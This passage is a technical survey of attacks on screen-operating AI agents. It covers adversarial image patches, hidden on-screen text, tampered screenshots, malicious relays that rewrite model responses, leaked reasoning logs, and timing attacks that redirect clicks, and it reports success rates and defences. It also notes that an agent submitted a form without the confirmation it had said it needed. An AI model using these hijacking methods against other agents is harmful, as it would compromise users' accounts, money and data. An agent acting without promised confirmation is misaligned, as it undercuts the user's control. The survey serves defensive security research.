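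These adjustments rely on gradients, so the attacker normally needs the model's weights. Someone without them could change one value at a time and query the model after each change, but one round on this image would take millions of queries. A more practical method, described in *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), uses open vision encoders as substitutes. A vision encoder is the component that converts an image into numbers for the rest of the model. The attacker alters an image until several of these encoders represent it much like a chosen target image. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that needs gradients only from the encoder, so it could in principle work against a model with a public encoder and a secret language component.

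### The malicious image patch study

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) trained images to make an agent write one of two complete harmful programs. One was meant to exhaust the computer's memory, and the other opened a pornographic website. They placed the image in the middle of a desktop wallpaper, where it covered about 14 percent of the screen, or in a post on the social network Bluesky, where it covered about 12 percent. Each pixel value could change by at most 25/255 of its range, and the changes to the wallpaper faded towards the edges of the patch.

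The agents came from Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment, and used Llama 3.2 Vision models. Before the model sees a screenshot, a separate program called a screen parser draws numbered boxes around buttons and icons and lists them as text. Gradients cannot pass through this parser, so the researchers optimised screenshots that already had the boxes and chose a patch that no box overlapped. They checked regularly whether the altered pixels had led the parser to draw a box inside the patch, and this never happened.

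The agent then resizes the screenshot to fit the model, which can blur or merge the altered pixels. The researchers replaced this step with an approximation that gradients can pass through, so the optimisation could account for the resizing. They also rounded every change to a whole number, because a screenshot cannot store fractions. The target output had to be in the exact format that the agent's software executes.

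The table gives the share of outputs that matched the target program exactly. The ranges cover both programs and both placements. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its words, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one.

| Training and test conditions | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained on one instruction and screen, tested on the same pair | 100% | 100% |
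| Same training, new instructions | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| Same training, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on 12 instructions and 12 screens, tested on new ones | 100% | 75–90% |
| Same training, new instructions, screens and parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |

An image trained on one screen failed on all the others, even though they differed only in details such as the position of the desktop icons or the other posts in the feed. Training on 12 screens solved this but took 20,000 to 28,000 optimisation steps, compared with 600 to 3,000 for a single screen. However, the patch stayed in the same place on the new screens. The wallpaper was fixed, no icon covered the patch, and the malicious post was always first in the feed.

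In another test, the agent had to open a browser and find Bluesky on its own, which usually took one to ten steps, before the researchers added the image to the page. On new feeds, the image made the agent output the target program in 42 to 67 percent of cases at temperature 0, so the agent's history of earlier steps made the attack less reliable but didn't stop it.

Transfer between models was much worse. One image, trained on three Llama models for about 74,000 steps, worked on each of them at least 91 percent of the time. It never worked on a fourth model, the untuned version of one of the three.

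### Chameleon and the changing page

A seller or someone who posts on social media rarely knows where their image will appear. In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for "Apple" twice on the shopping site JD.com and found the same product in different positions, next to different products and banners. They argue that earlier studies kept the page nearly constant and so overstated how realistic their attacks were.

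Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker is an ordinary user who uploads one image. The attacker knows the site's general layout but not the image's position, the content around it, the visitor's instruction or the agent's earlier actions. The attacker does have the model's weights, which the researchers justify by noting that many popular agents use open models.

Their attack, Chameleon, trains the image on a large number of simulated pages:

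1. GPT-4o turns a real page from the site into an empty template.
2. A program fills the template with real products or posts, drawn from more than 5,000 per site on average, and varies the position of the attacker's image.
3. Another model writes an instruction that a user might give on that page.
4. The optimisation adjusts the image to make the target output more likely, and repeats the process with a new page, for 5,000 steps in total.

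Chameleon also tries to draw the model's attention to the image. Attention weights determine how much each part of the screenshot contributes to each token the model writes. The optimisation minimises the sum

L = L_CE + 0.3 × (A_out / A_in)

where L_CE falls as the target output becomes more likely, A_in is the average attention inside the attacker's image, and A_out is the average attention elsewhere. If attention outside is twice as strong as inside, the second term is 0.6. If it is half as strong, the term falls to 0.15.

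The target output was a command to open the attacker's web address. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 1,200 simulated pages for each of six websites, limited pixel changes to 32/255, and counted only exact matches. The four agents used two models specialised for interfaces, UI-TARS and OS-Atlas, and two general models, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5. The last two rows give the averages for earlier methods, one that optimises an image without a surrounding page and one based on malicious image patches.

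| Website | UI-TARS | OS-Atlas | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 20.8% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 37.2% |
| Taobao | 22.6% | 33.2% | 14.4% | 43.0% |
| RedNote | 23.3% | 26.4% | 17.6% | 60.8% |
| Bilibili | 41.6% | 35.5% | 22.4% | 50.8% |
| NetEase Cloud Music | 41.1% | 43.8% | 25.9% | 76.6% |
| QQ Music | 8.1% | 33.1% | 9.9% | 32.1% |
| **Chameleon, average** | 26.2% | 32.6% | 16.6% | 50.1% |
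| Image without a page, average | 3.9% | 5.3% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| Image patch method, average | 5.8% | 6.8% | 8.6% | 11.1% |

The earlier methods largely failed under these conditions, although an average success rate of up to 11 percent could still be worthwhile for an attacker who can upload images for free. The changing pages only partly explain the patch method's drop from nearly 100 percent, because Zhang and colleagues also used their own version of the method, with 12 handmade screenshots per image, and tested it on different models with a different target.

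The tests of Chameleon's own components are better evidence that varied pages matter. Training on 100 manually collected screenshots instead of the simulated pages lowered the average rate from 32.6 to 16.7 percent on OS-Atlas and from 50.1 to 34.0 percent on LLaVA-1.5. Removing the attention term lowered it by only 4.6 and 7.5 percentage points, respectively.

The test pages had different images and instructions from the training pages but came from the same simulator, so performance on the live sites could be lower. The main tests also cover single decisions, each with a randomly chosen list of earlier actions.

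Zhang and colleagues ran one closed-loop demonstration, in which a UI-TARS agent controlled a browser on a local copy of NetEase Cloud Music. The user asked it to open the first recommended playlist. The agent did so when the page contained the original image, but immediately went to the attacker's promotional site when the page contained the altered one. This shows that the attack can work in a running agent, but one demonstration doesn't give a success rate, and the page was static.

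### How the assumptions decide the result

Chameleon did much worse when other researchers tested it under different conditions. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, tested agents that choose from a list of labelled page elements. They counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked the attacker's element. Chameleon succeeded in 17.4 percent of cases on average, and their own attack, WebMirage, in 91.9 percent.

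The comparison puts Chameleon at a disadvantage because Han and colleagues replaced its fixed web address with a fixed element label, but an element's label can change whenever the page does. WebMirage updates the label for every training page. It also uses the agent's code to find which words of the model's answer the agent acts on, and optimises only for those. When it optimised for the whole answer instead, its success rate fell to 70.4 percent. An attacker who knows both the model and the agent's software therefore has a considerable advantage.

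In Seip and Hein's web shop, Chameleon got the agent to choose the attacker's product in 31.1 percent of tests, compared with 20.7 percent for unaltered photos. The tests limited pixel changes to 8/255, a quarter of the original limit. Seip and Hein's own attack reached 83.7 percent across four models. A low rate for an older attack is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, because the attack may just be poorly suited to the new test.

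A fixed layout can matter as much as the choice of attack. The *AgentHijack* image stopped working when it moved away from its trained position. An earlier attack that Han and colleagues trained on a single screenshot succeeded in 8 to 20 percent of cases on familiar pages and in at most 5.5 percent on rearranged ones. WebMirage was trained on many layouts, and its success rate fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points on rearranged pages.

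Smaller images appear to give the attacker less influence. WebMirage succeeded in 69 to 80 percent of cases on home-service sites, which often use small thumbnails, and in 88 to 98 percent on the other kinds of site. Seip and Hein's average fell to 50.5 percent on a booking page with eight smaller listings instead of five. Other differences may also explain these results, since home-service users often ask for qualities that a photo can't show, and the booking page gave the agent prices and ratings to consider.

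The pixel limit has a clearer effect because researchers can change it without changing anything else. On the same shopping tasks, WebMirage succeeded in 73.2 percent of cases at 8/255, 93.8 percent at 16/255 and 98.9 percent at 32/255. When Seip and Hein lowered their limit from 8/255 to 4/255, success on Qwen3-VL fell from 99 to 60 percent under the prompt used in training.

The website's processing of an uploaded image can also determine whether an attack succeeds. In Seip and Hein's tests, ordinary JPEG compression reduced the success rate from 75–98 percent to 19–28 percent, close to the rate for unaltered photos. When they included compression in the training, the success rate recovered to 32–53 percent. WebMirage, with twice the pixel limit, still succeeded in 75 percent of cases after similar compression.

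In the invoice example, the attacker could hide such an image in the logo of the fake email. They would need the weights of the agent's model or of a closely related one, and they would have to account for how large the mail program displays the logo, where the email appears on the screen and any compression before the image reaches the model. A threat model that includes only "the attacker controls an image" omits these conditions.

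### Transfer to closed commercial models

Most of these attacks transfer only between closely related models. WebMirage images succeeded in 81 to 94 percent of cases on relatives of the model used for training, but in only 5 to 24 percent on models from other families. Chameleon had some success between Qwen2-VL and the two interface models built from it, but none in any pairing with LLaVA-1.5. When Ran and Zhao moved click-coordinate attacks between OS-Atlas and UGround, they achieved hits on only 3 to 9 percent of tasks.

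Even a closely related model is not always vulnerable. Seip and Hein's photos worked almost equally well on three of four fine-tuned versions, but their success rate fell by 37 to 46 percentage points on the fourth. The malicious image patch failed completely on the fourth Llama model it was tested on, possibly because it had to make the model produce a whole program word for word, whereas the shop attack only has to change a preference.

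The evidence so far suggests that these images rarely steer closed models. Seip and Hein trained one photo on three open models at once, then tested it on two small commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the product in about 25 percent of tests with the altered photo, compared with 21 to 24 percent with the original. GPT-5.4-nano chose it slightly less often with the altered photo. Yang and colleagues, who planted visible icons instead, go further and say pixel attacks can't be used on closed commercial systems because the attacks need gradients.

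Altered images can change what closed models report seeing. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In one, all three target models described an altered picture of a pizza as a scene with elephants. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) finds direct transfer to commercial models less effective because they differ more from the substitute models, but improves it by combining several substitutes and varying the image during training. In these tests the altered picture is the model's whole visual input, whereas an agent sees it as a small part of a busy screen. A wrong description is also easier to cause than a specific click or command.

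An agent built on a closed model may also depend on an open component. Aichberger and colleagues describe an earlier attack on the captioning model that some agents use to turn images into text. The attacker alters an image so that the captioning model produces a misleading caption, which the main model then reads. An attacker with the captioning model's weights can therefore influence the agent without access to the main model.

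## What can an attacker observe or replace inside the agent's pipeline?

The comments, pop-ups and altered images described so far all reach the agent as part of an ordinary screen. On some real systems, other software can also read or change the screenshot before it reaches the model, or the model's chosen action before the program carries it out. Most threat models assume no such interference, so the model receives an accurate screenshot and the program does exactly what the model chose.

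The table follows one screenshot through an agent that runs on a computer and operates a phone.

| Stage | What an attacker might do | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone display | Add content that the user can't see | An app that may draw over other apps |
| Saved screenshot | Alter the image before the agent collects it | An app with access to shared storage |
| Network | Infer which agent is running from encrypted traffic | Someone who can monitor the connection |
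| Relay between agent and model | Read the screenshot and rewrite the model's answer | Whoever runs the relay |
| Command to the phone | Read the text that the agent types | Another app on the phone |
| Logs | Read instructions, screen contents or reasoning | Anyone who can open the records |

### Seven attacks on Android agents

*(A)I Sees What You Don't* tested the parts of this path that a malicious phone app can reach. The study covers five open-source agent frameworks that run on a computer and control the phone through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool for app developers. The attacker has persuaded the victim to install the app but can't modify Android, the framework or the model.

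Three of the attacks exploit differences between how people and agents perceive a screen. One displays text at 2 to 5 percent opacity, which the researchers consider too faint for people to see. Another hides text behind the phone's rounded corners or camera cutout. A screenshot still includes those pixels because it is a full rectangle. On a Google Pixel 4, the hidden strip 12 pixels below the top edge is nearly 80 pixels wide, enough for a short command. The third covers an app's login page with a copy. A person could see this copy, but might be more suspicious of an unexpected login page than an agent with a password to enter would be.

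The other four exploit the channels that agent frameworks use to operate other apps. Android has no dedicated channel for this, so the frameworks repurpose ADB, shared files and system messages, which offer little protection against other apps on the phone.

| Attack | Access the app needs | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Faint text | Drawing over other apps | All five |
| Text in hidden screen areas | Drawing over other apps | All five |
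| Fake login page | Accessibility service | All five |
| Altered screenshot file | Shared storage | All except MobA |
| Reading text from system messages | None | Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM, MobA |
| Reading text through accessibility | Accessibility service | All five |
| Running a command on the computer | Depends on how the text reaches the agent | All except Open-AutoGLM |

The researchers made 20 attempts per framework, and the attacks almost always succeeded where they applied. But for faint text, hidden areas and altered screenshots, success meant only that the model read the planted content, which was usually a harmless phrase. These results show that an attacker can reliably get content to the model unseen, but not how often an agent would obey it.

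The clearest case of tampering inside the pipeline is a malicious app altering the agent's screenshots. Four frameworks save each screenshot under a predictable name in shared storage and copy it to the computer 50 to 500 milliseconds later. The app edits the file during that delay. The phone's display doesn't change, so even a user watching closely will see nothing wrong. MobA avoids this attack by sending the image straight to the computer without saving a file.

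The researchers also hid content in a screenshot's colour information, because people notice small changes in colour less than changes in brightness. All six models tested could read it. The researchers suggest that an attacker could send such pictures through a messaging service, with no malicious app on the phone, but they do not report testing this. Messaging services often compress pictures, and common methods discard fine colour detail, so the hidden content might not survive.

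An app needs no permission to read text from system messages, but how much leaks depends on the framework. Open-AutoGLM broadcasts everything it types. MobA broadcasts a piece of text only if it contains characters outside the basic English set, and Mobile-Agent-v3 broadcasts only those characters. The attack worked every time on all three because the test used a name with such characters. An account number made of ordinary letters and digits would leak through this channel from Open-AutoGLM but not from Mobile-Agent-v3.

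The study's most serious demonstration combined three attacks on AppAgent after a user asked it to send a WeChat message. A faint notice with instructions to wait delayed the agent's next screenshot, giving the malicious app more time to alter the file. The altered image then gave the agent text to type. AppAgent placed that text inside a command on the computer without marking it as plain text, so the computer executed part of it.

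An app confined to the phone had therefore run a command on the computer, although the command only created a harmless file. The researchers give no success rate for the full chain. Their abstract describes arbitrary command execution without "any privilege permissions", but the chain needed permission to draw over other apps and to use shared storage. The only attack that needs no permission can read text but not change anything.

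### Between the agent and the model

The screenshot next travels to the model, usually over an encrypted connection. Encryption stops an observer from reading the screenshot or changing the agent's action, but it doesn't hide the size and timing of the data. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) shows that these patterns can identify which specialised agent someone is using, and that using a diagnostic agent, for example, may suggest that the user is a doctor. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.866 for the method, where 1 would mean no missed or mistaken identifications.

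A relay can both read and replace the messages between an agent and its model, because it decrypts each message and encrypts it again before passing it on. Some users send their requests through these third-party services to save money or get around regional restrictions. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* that users agree to let the relay read their traffic, but nothing prevents it from rewriting the model's answer. The agent cannot check that an action came from the model.

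Luo and colleagues tested this attack on coding agents and agents that call tools through text. On the ASB benchmark, changing one field of the model's response diverted the agent in 89.1 percent of tasks while the user's task still finished, compared with 42.6 percent for prompt injection. The relay changes the response after the model produces it, so the model's resistance to manipulation offers no protection. They did not test agents that work from screenshots, but a click position or typed text is also a field in a response. In the invoice example, the model could choose Alder Print's real account number and the relay could replace it before the agent fills in the form.

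Some relays tamper with traffic. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 paid and 400 free relays. Nine inserted malicious code into responses, 17 touched login credentials the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency from a researcher's wallet. The sample came from online marketplaces and public communities, so the rate of about 2 percent for malicious code may not apply to established providers.

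Luo and colleagues propose that the model's provider sign the fields that determine an action, so that a small program on the user's computer can reject any altered response. The check stopped every altered response in their tests, but it requires the provider's cooperation. A valid signature also would not show whether someone had altered the screenshot before it left the phone.

### When an agent's reasoning leaks

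Many models write out their reasoning before they act, including what they see, what they plan to do and whether a page looks safe. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, treats this text as something an attacker can observe and exploit. An attacker who knows that the agent is about to look for a download button can prepare a fake one. The reasoning can also contain file names, guesses about the user's preferences and judgements about which pages to trust. It is useful to an attacker if it predicts what the agent will do, even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model works.

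Jones and colleagues assume a remote attacker who can control web pages, linked files, interface elements and tool outputs, but can't tamper with the agent's platform or the model's weights. Their main experiment on reasoning goes beyond these assumptions. They ran OpenAI's Operator model on a virtual machine and changed a logging function to write the model's reasoning to a desktop file named as if only administrators could read it. The file contained planned steps that were missing from the summary shown to the user.

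A remote attacker could not have changed that function. In one variant, the researchers told the model to type its plan into a notepad. In another, they gave it a fictitious developer tool that returned its reasoning. These variants are better evidence that a model will reveal its reasoning in a place that seems private, but they too required control over the instructions or the tools. The experiments show that hidden reasoning can end up in readable places, but they don't show that an outsider can easily collect it.

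Reasoning has also been visible in a product in public use. In *AgenticBlabbering*, the security company Guardio describes capturing traffic between Perplexity's AI browser Comet and Perplexity's servers. The traffic contained reasoning, commands and security concerns that users did not see in the chat window, and Guardio used it as feedback to refine a phishing page. Guardio intercepted traffic on its own machine, which is much easier than intercepting a stranger's. The screenshots were more exposed, because Comet kept them in public cloud storage where anyone with the full link could open them without signing in. A screenshot of the bookkeeper's inbox or bank page would reveal far more than a line of reasoning.

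System logs and saved session histories can leak similar information. In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined four commercial phone agents and five open frameworks. Three of the commercial agents wrote sensitive information to Android's system log, but none of the open frameworks did. One agent logged screen contents and click positions, and another logged several rounds of user instructions. The researchers read the log from a connected computer. Other apps can usually read it only if the phone has debugging enabled or its owner has removed Android's normal restrictions. On computers, the browser-agent framework Browser Use saves a full history of each session. According to *AgentTell* (2026), this history includes the model's output, page addresses and the result of every action. It helps developers find errors, but anyone who copies the file gets a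 detailed record of the user's task.

### Three design faults

Jones and colleagues trace the weaknesses they found to three faults in how developers build these agents. They studied Operator in detail and report similar results on several internal systems, but they keep the details of those systems confidential, so outsiders can't check how widely the faults occur. They present individual demonstrations without success rates. OpenAI has since introduced mitigations.

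The first fault is the lack of input provenance described earlier. In one test, a forum post recommended a browser-based text editor and gave instructions for saving files with it. Operator followed this advice through a series of ordinary-looking steps. When it opened a downloaded spreadsheet, the attacker's code ran inside the agent's isolated environment.

An agent's click may also do something other than what the interface shows. Jones and colleagues built a page with an "Enter the blog" button placed exactly over a hidden payment form from another site. When asked to enter the blog, Operator clicked the button and triggered a simulated payment. The trap as they describe it was in place from the start, so even an instant click would have triggered the payment, though they present it partly as a timing problem, like changes to a live screen during the agent's delay.

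The remaining fault is insufficient control over what the agent retains (memory) and what it may do on the user's behalf (delegation). In one test, the user asked the agent to fill in a form "ASAP". The agent took a name and phone number from a text file on the computer and sometimes submitted the form, even though it had said it would need confirmation. There is less evidence on memory because the paper leaves attacks that persist across sessions to future work.

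### Is the fault in the model or the framework?

In the Android study, AppAgent, AppAgentX and MobA all used GPT-4o but were vulnerable to different attacks. Altering screenshots worked only on the first two, and reading system messages worked only on MobA. Since the model was the same, these differences come from how each framework moves images and text.

Wu and colleagues also ran their five open frameworks on GPT-4o. One attack added a window that disrupted the phone's structured list of screen elements. It succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 attempts on the three frameworks that relied on this list, and in none on the two that used only screenshots. Another attack, which put misleading text on the screen, succeeded in 9 and 10 of 10 attempts on the screenshot-only frameworks, and in 2 to 6 on the others. The input a framework uses can therefore protect it against one attack while increasing the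 risk from another.

Developers can fix some framework faults without retraining a model. OSV's *CVE-2026-35394* (2026) describes a flaw in mobile-mcp, a tool that lets models control phones. The tool passed web addresses to Android without checking them, which could trigger phone calls or text messages. An update fixed the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81562* (2026) describes a command-injection flaw in another phone-control tool, claude-in-mobile, which an update also fixed. Developers can similarly prevent the command attack on AppAgent by passing the model's text to the computer as plain data.

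Android itself has other weaknesses. An app with accessibility access can read text as it appears in other apps, including passwords, whether a person or an agent enters it. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* recommends that frameworks protect shared memory and delete temporary files, but neither measure would stop an app that receives the text directly from Android.

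## What can an attacker change between the screenshot and the click?

Even an unaltered screenshot may be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent captures the inbox when Alder Print's message is at the top, and the model decides to click it. Before the agent clicks, another email arrives and pushes the list down a row, so the click opens the new message instead.

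This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. Security researchers call this type "time of check to time of use", and it has long affected file systems. A program checks that the file at a certain path is safe to open, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, trace the fault to the path, because the same path can later point to a different file. The button at a given screen position can also change. Jones and colleagues named this risk for computer-use agents in 2025, and several studies measured it in 2026.

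### Visual atomicity

If T_obs is the time of the screenshot and T_act the time of the click, the observation-to-action gap is T_act − T_obs. Visual atomicity is the name for the agent's assumption that the screen is the same at both times. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* defines a violation for a click at position c by two conditions:

- At T_obs, c lies inside the element that the agent intends to click.
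- At T_act, a different element, which the attacker controls, occupies c.

In the earlier example, the agent plans to click the bank's Confirm button at (752, 621). Say the screenshot is taken at 0 seconds and the click arrives at 6.5 seconds. If a malicious program opens a window over that part of the screen at 1 second, the window receives the click. If the window opens at 7 seconds, it is too late to affect this click.

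The second condition is too narrow for some attacks, because the click may land on a genuine button in someone else's app. Jiang and colleagues define a violation more broadly, as an action that refers to a different element or value at the click than it did at the screenshot. Their definition also covers a Buy button that stays in place while the price next to it rises.

The screen can also change between the screenshot and the click without an attacker. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) asked an agent to click a balloon drifting across the screen at 8 pixels per second. The agent succeeded in every trial when the balloon paused for it and in none when the balloon kept moving, even though its clicks arrived before the deadline. An attacker only has to cause such a change at the right time and place.

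### Action Rebinding on Android

*Mind the Gap*, a paper accepted at the 2026 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, describes an attack called Action Rebinding. The attacker's app is on the victim's phone but has none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous, such as sending text messages or reading contacts. The app cannot see the agent's prompts, model or network traffic, but the attacker can rehearse on a similar phone to learn where other apps place their buttons and how long the agent takes to act.

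The attack begins when the user asks the agent to do something in the attacker's app, such as write a note:

1. **Display.** The app shows a "New note" button at the position where a shopping app has its Purchase button.
2. **Decision.** The agent captures the screen, and the model decides to tap "New note".
3. **Switch.** Before the tap arrives, the attacker's app brings the shopping app to the front, which Android allows without special permission.
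4. **Tap.** The agent taps the planned position and presses Purchase.

The first screen contains no planted instruction, so a filter for malicious text has nothing to detect. The model's reasoning from that screen is also sound.

The researchers tested six open-source agents. The average gap between the screenshot and the tap ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and task, and was stable enough for an attacker to time the switch in advance. Redirecting a single tap worked every time on all six agents.

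That figure counts taps that reached the intended button in the other app, and one tap is not always enough to cause harm. A single tap could take a photo or send a text message, but other tasks, including the online purchase in the tests, needed several. To get several taps, the attacker exploits the way the agent handles errors. When the agent notices it is in the wrong app, it usually returns to the attacker's app to try again. By then, the attacker's app is showing a new button, aligned with the next one the attacker wants to press in the other app.

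Three of the five agents measured returned to the attacker's app in every trial. The other two tended to press the back button and returned in only 45.7 percent of trials. The researchers got around this by posting a notification over the back button, so that the agent tapped the notification and reopened the attacker's app. One of the four security scanners they tried flagged the request to post notifications as dangerous, so the claim of "zero dangerous permissions" describes single-tap attacks better than these longer chains.

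Confirmation dialogs were another obstacle. When a dialog asked whether to delete all selected files, the agents refused in 59 of 60 trials. The researchers then had the attacker's app claim, before the dialog appeared, that the phone's cache was full and needed clearing. The last column of the table shows how often each agent then accepted the dialog. The third column counts the attack tasks that worked, out of those the agent could perform.

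| Agent | Average gap, by task | Attack tasks completed | Deletion confirmed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 10.96–15.43 s | 15 of 15 | 3 of 10 |
| Droidrun | 10.95–11.98 s | 15 of 15 | 8 of 10 |
| mobile-use | 9.90–11.19 s | 14 of 14 | 4 of 10 |
| AppAgent | Not reported | 10 of 15 | 3 of 10 |
| mobiagent | 5.50–5.58 s | 13 of 14 | 6 of 10 |
| AutoGLM | 4.18–5.18 s | 13 of 15 | 10 of 10 |

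This version of the attack relies on both timing and misleading content of the kind described earlier, in this case the false claim about the cache. Longer attacks also depend on the phone's layout. AutoGLM accepted every confirmation in this test but failed the full file-deletion task because the attacker's notification covered the Delete button on the test phone.

Restricting an agent to approved apps made the attack more reliable. The agent treated the unexpected app as an error and went straight back to the attacker's app. The researchers did not test any defences. A person watching the phone would see the shopping app appear, but the researchers suggest that the attacker's app could use the phone's motion sensors to wait until it is lying still and probably unattended.

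### Three changes on a desktop

The gap is similar on desktops. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* measured a mean of 6.51 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Ten tasks give only a rough average, but even the shortest gap was long enough for an attack, because a program can open a window in tens of milliseconds.

The attacker's program already runs in the user's session. One second after the screenshot, it covers the screen with a new window, raises a small hidden window over the button the agent is about to click, or activates a transparent web page layer that sends the form to the attacker. The table gives the share of 45 trials per model in which the attack redirected the click. A trial with the transparent layer counts only if the browser also sent the form to the attacker's address.

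| Change after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full-screen window | 66.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Small window over the button | 100.0% | 57.8% | 0.0% |
| Transparent layer on the page | 100.0% | 91.1% | 100.0% |

The differences between models in the second row mostly reflect where each model clicks, so the row shouldn't be read as a safety ranking. The attacker's window ran from 100 to 310 pixels across and from 215 to 295 down. Claude clicked the "Place Order" button at (140, 247), inside the window. GPT-4o aimed about 50 pixels lower, so only some of its clicks landed on the window. Qwen3.6-plus clicked between about 300 and 316 pixels down, just below the window.

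An attacker who knew which model the victim used could move the window. The study predicts that this would bring the success rate back to nearly 100 percent, but did not test it. The attack's zero success rate against Qwen is therefore no evidence that the model detected or resisted it. The other two changes cover the whole screen or page, so the exact position of the click matters much less.

The transparent layer looks the same whether or not it is active, so the attacker has no obvious need to wait for the screenshot before activating it. The attack would probably also work if the layer were active from the start, like the hidden payment form that Jones and colleagues tested.

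### Checking the screen again

The same study tested a defence that takes a second screenshot just before each click and compares it with the first. The 160-by-160-pixel square around the planned click must have a similarity score of at least 0.92, where 1 means identical. Elsewhere on the screen, no more than 0.2 percent of pixels may change noticeably. The program cancels the click if either test fails or if it finds a new window with a title such as "security" or "warning". The whole check takes less than 0.1 seconds.

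With Claude Opus 4.6, the check stopped the attack in all 180 trials that used windows. Half of these trials are weak evidence, because they used a corner banner or a central dialog box, which redirected no clicks even without the check. The other 90 trials are much stronger evidence, because they used the full-screen window and the small raised window, which redirected 75 of 90 clicks without the check.

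The check stopped only 1 of 45 attacks with the transparent layer, and it stopped that one because of unrelated movement on the page. The check compares pixels, so it cannot detect a change that leaves every pixel the same. *Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026) makes a similar point about tabs the agent has not opened and about records that no visible page displays. To verify these, a program has to open the relevant page or query the application directly.

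A check before every click also has to avoid false alarms. The desktop study had none in 30 ordinary trials, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10 percent. Abrich calculates that with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 25-step task is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72.3 percent. Busy pages could make false alarms more common. On a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen, the 0.2 percent limit is about 4,100 pixels, roughly a 64 by 64 square, and a rotating advertisement could easily change more than that.

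Abrich, who works at the automation company OpenAdapt.AI, recommends checking only the few actions that save, send or otherwise change something. If a task has two such actions and the false alarm rate for each check is still 5 percent, the chance of a false alarm during the task falls to about 10 percent. But a timing attack can turn a harmless action into a consequential one. In the Android example, the agent meant only to open a new note, so a program that checked only purchases would have let the tap through.

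### The same race on a web page

An attacker who controls only a web page can exploit the gap too. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages of their own and five real websites. In five of the 14 cases, the layout changed, for example when a subscription pop-up covered the link the agent was about to click. In most of the others, the information on the page changed. In one, the agent had to buy a plane ticket for no more than 600 dollars, and the price rose from 500 to 700 after the agent had read it. In the remaining cases, a one-time password or a CAPTCHA expired.

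Seven agents failed all 14 cases. They clicked at screen positions, so a small change in layout could send the click to a different element. The other three agents selected elements through the page's structure and passed all five layout cases. The intended element received the click if it was still there, and the action usually failed if it was gone. This is close to the standard set by Choudhary and colleagues, who require the action to reach the object the agent intended to use.

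Selecting the right element did not help when the information around it had changed, and these three agents failed all nine of the other cases. Some of those failures were minor. In two cases, an agent failed if it reported a share or Bitcoin price that was a few seconds old. The study scored only whether the mismatch occurred, not what an attacker could do next.

As a defence, Jiang and colleagues monitored the page's structure and the size of its elements while the model was deciding. If either changed, the program cancelled the action and alerted the user. They ran each case ten times on OpenAI's sample agent and counted it as a failure if the attack worked in any run. Failures fell from 14 of 14 cases to none. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions made no difference, because the model still had only the old screenshot.

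Monitoring the page's structure might also detect the transparent layer that the desktop check missed. The desktop study proposes such a defence but does not implement it. The defence would face a stronger attacker than Jiang and colleagues assumed, because a program that can rewrite the page from outside might also be able to disable the monitor.

Even with monitoring, there was a delay of about 0.13 seconds between the final check and the click. To exploit it, an attacker has to guess when the model will finish. If the model is equally likely to finish at any time between a and b seconds, and the remaining delay is w, the attacker's best chance is:

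w / (b − a)

For a model that takes 10 to 15 seconds, the attacker's expected chance of success is 0.13 / 5, or 2.6 percent. The measured rates were lower, with 2 successes in 1,000 trials when the attacker changed the page at a fixed time and 3 in 1,000 at random times.

Agent developers cannot remove this last delay on their own, because browsers have no way to check a page and click on it in a single step. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding a way for browsers to briefly freeze part of a page, or to accept a click only if the target is still the same element.

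### What should the agent do after a change?

Asking the model to decide again after the screen changes opens a new gap between screenshot and click. In Chen and Wang's test with a balloon moving at 2 pixels per second, the original click hit the target in all 100 trials. When the program detected the movement and restarted the model, the new click missed every time because the balloon had moved again during the extra seconds.

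Updating only the position of the pending click took about a thousandth of a second and succeeded in every trial, even at speeds where the original click always missed. But these updates were written for specific tasks and were not tested against an attacker. A program that follows a moving button would have to check that it had found the same button and not a copy. Updating the position also cannot correct a decision that no longer makes sense. When a trading signal reversed between the screenshot and the click, the model had to decide again.

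Faster agents would give attackers less time. Chen and Wang's system cut the median response time by 85.5 percent compared with an existing agent running the same model, but its responses still took far longer than the tens of milliseconds needed to open a window.

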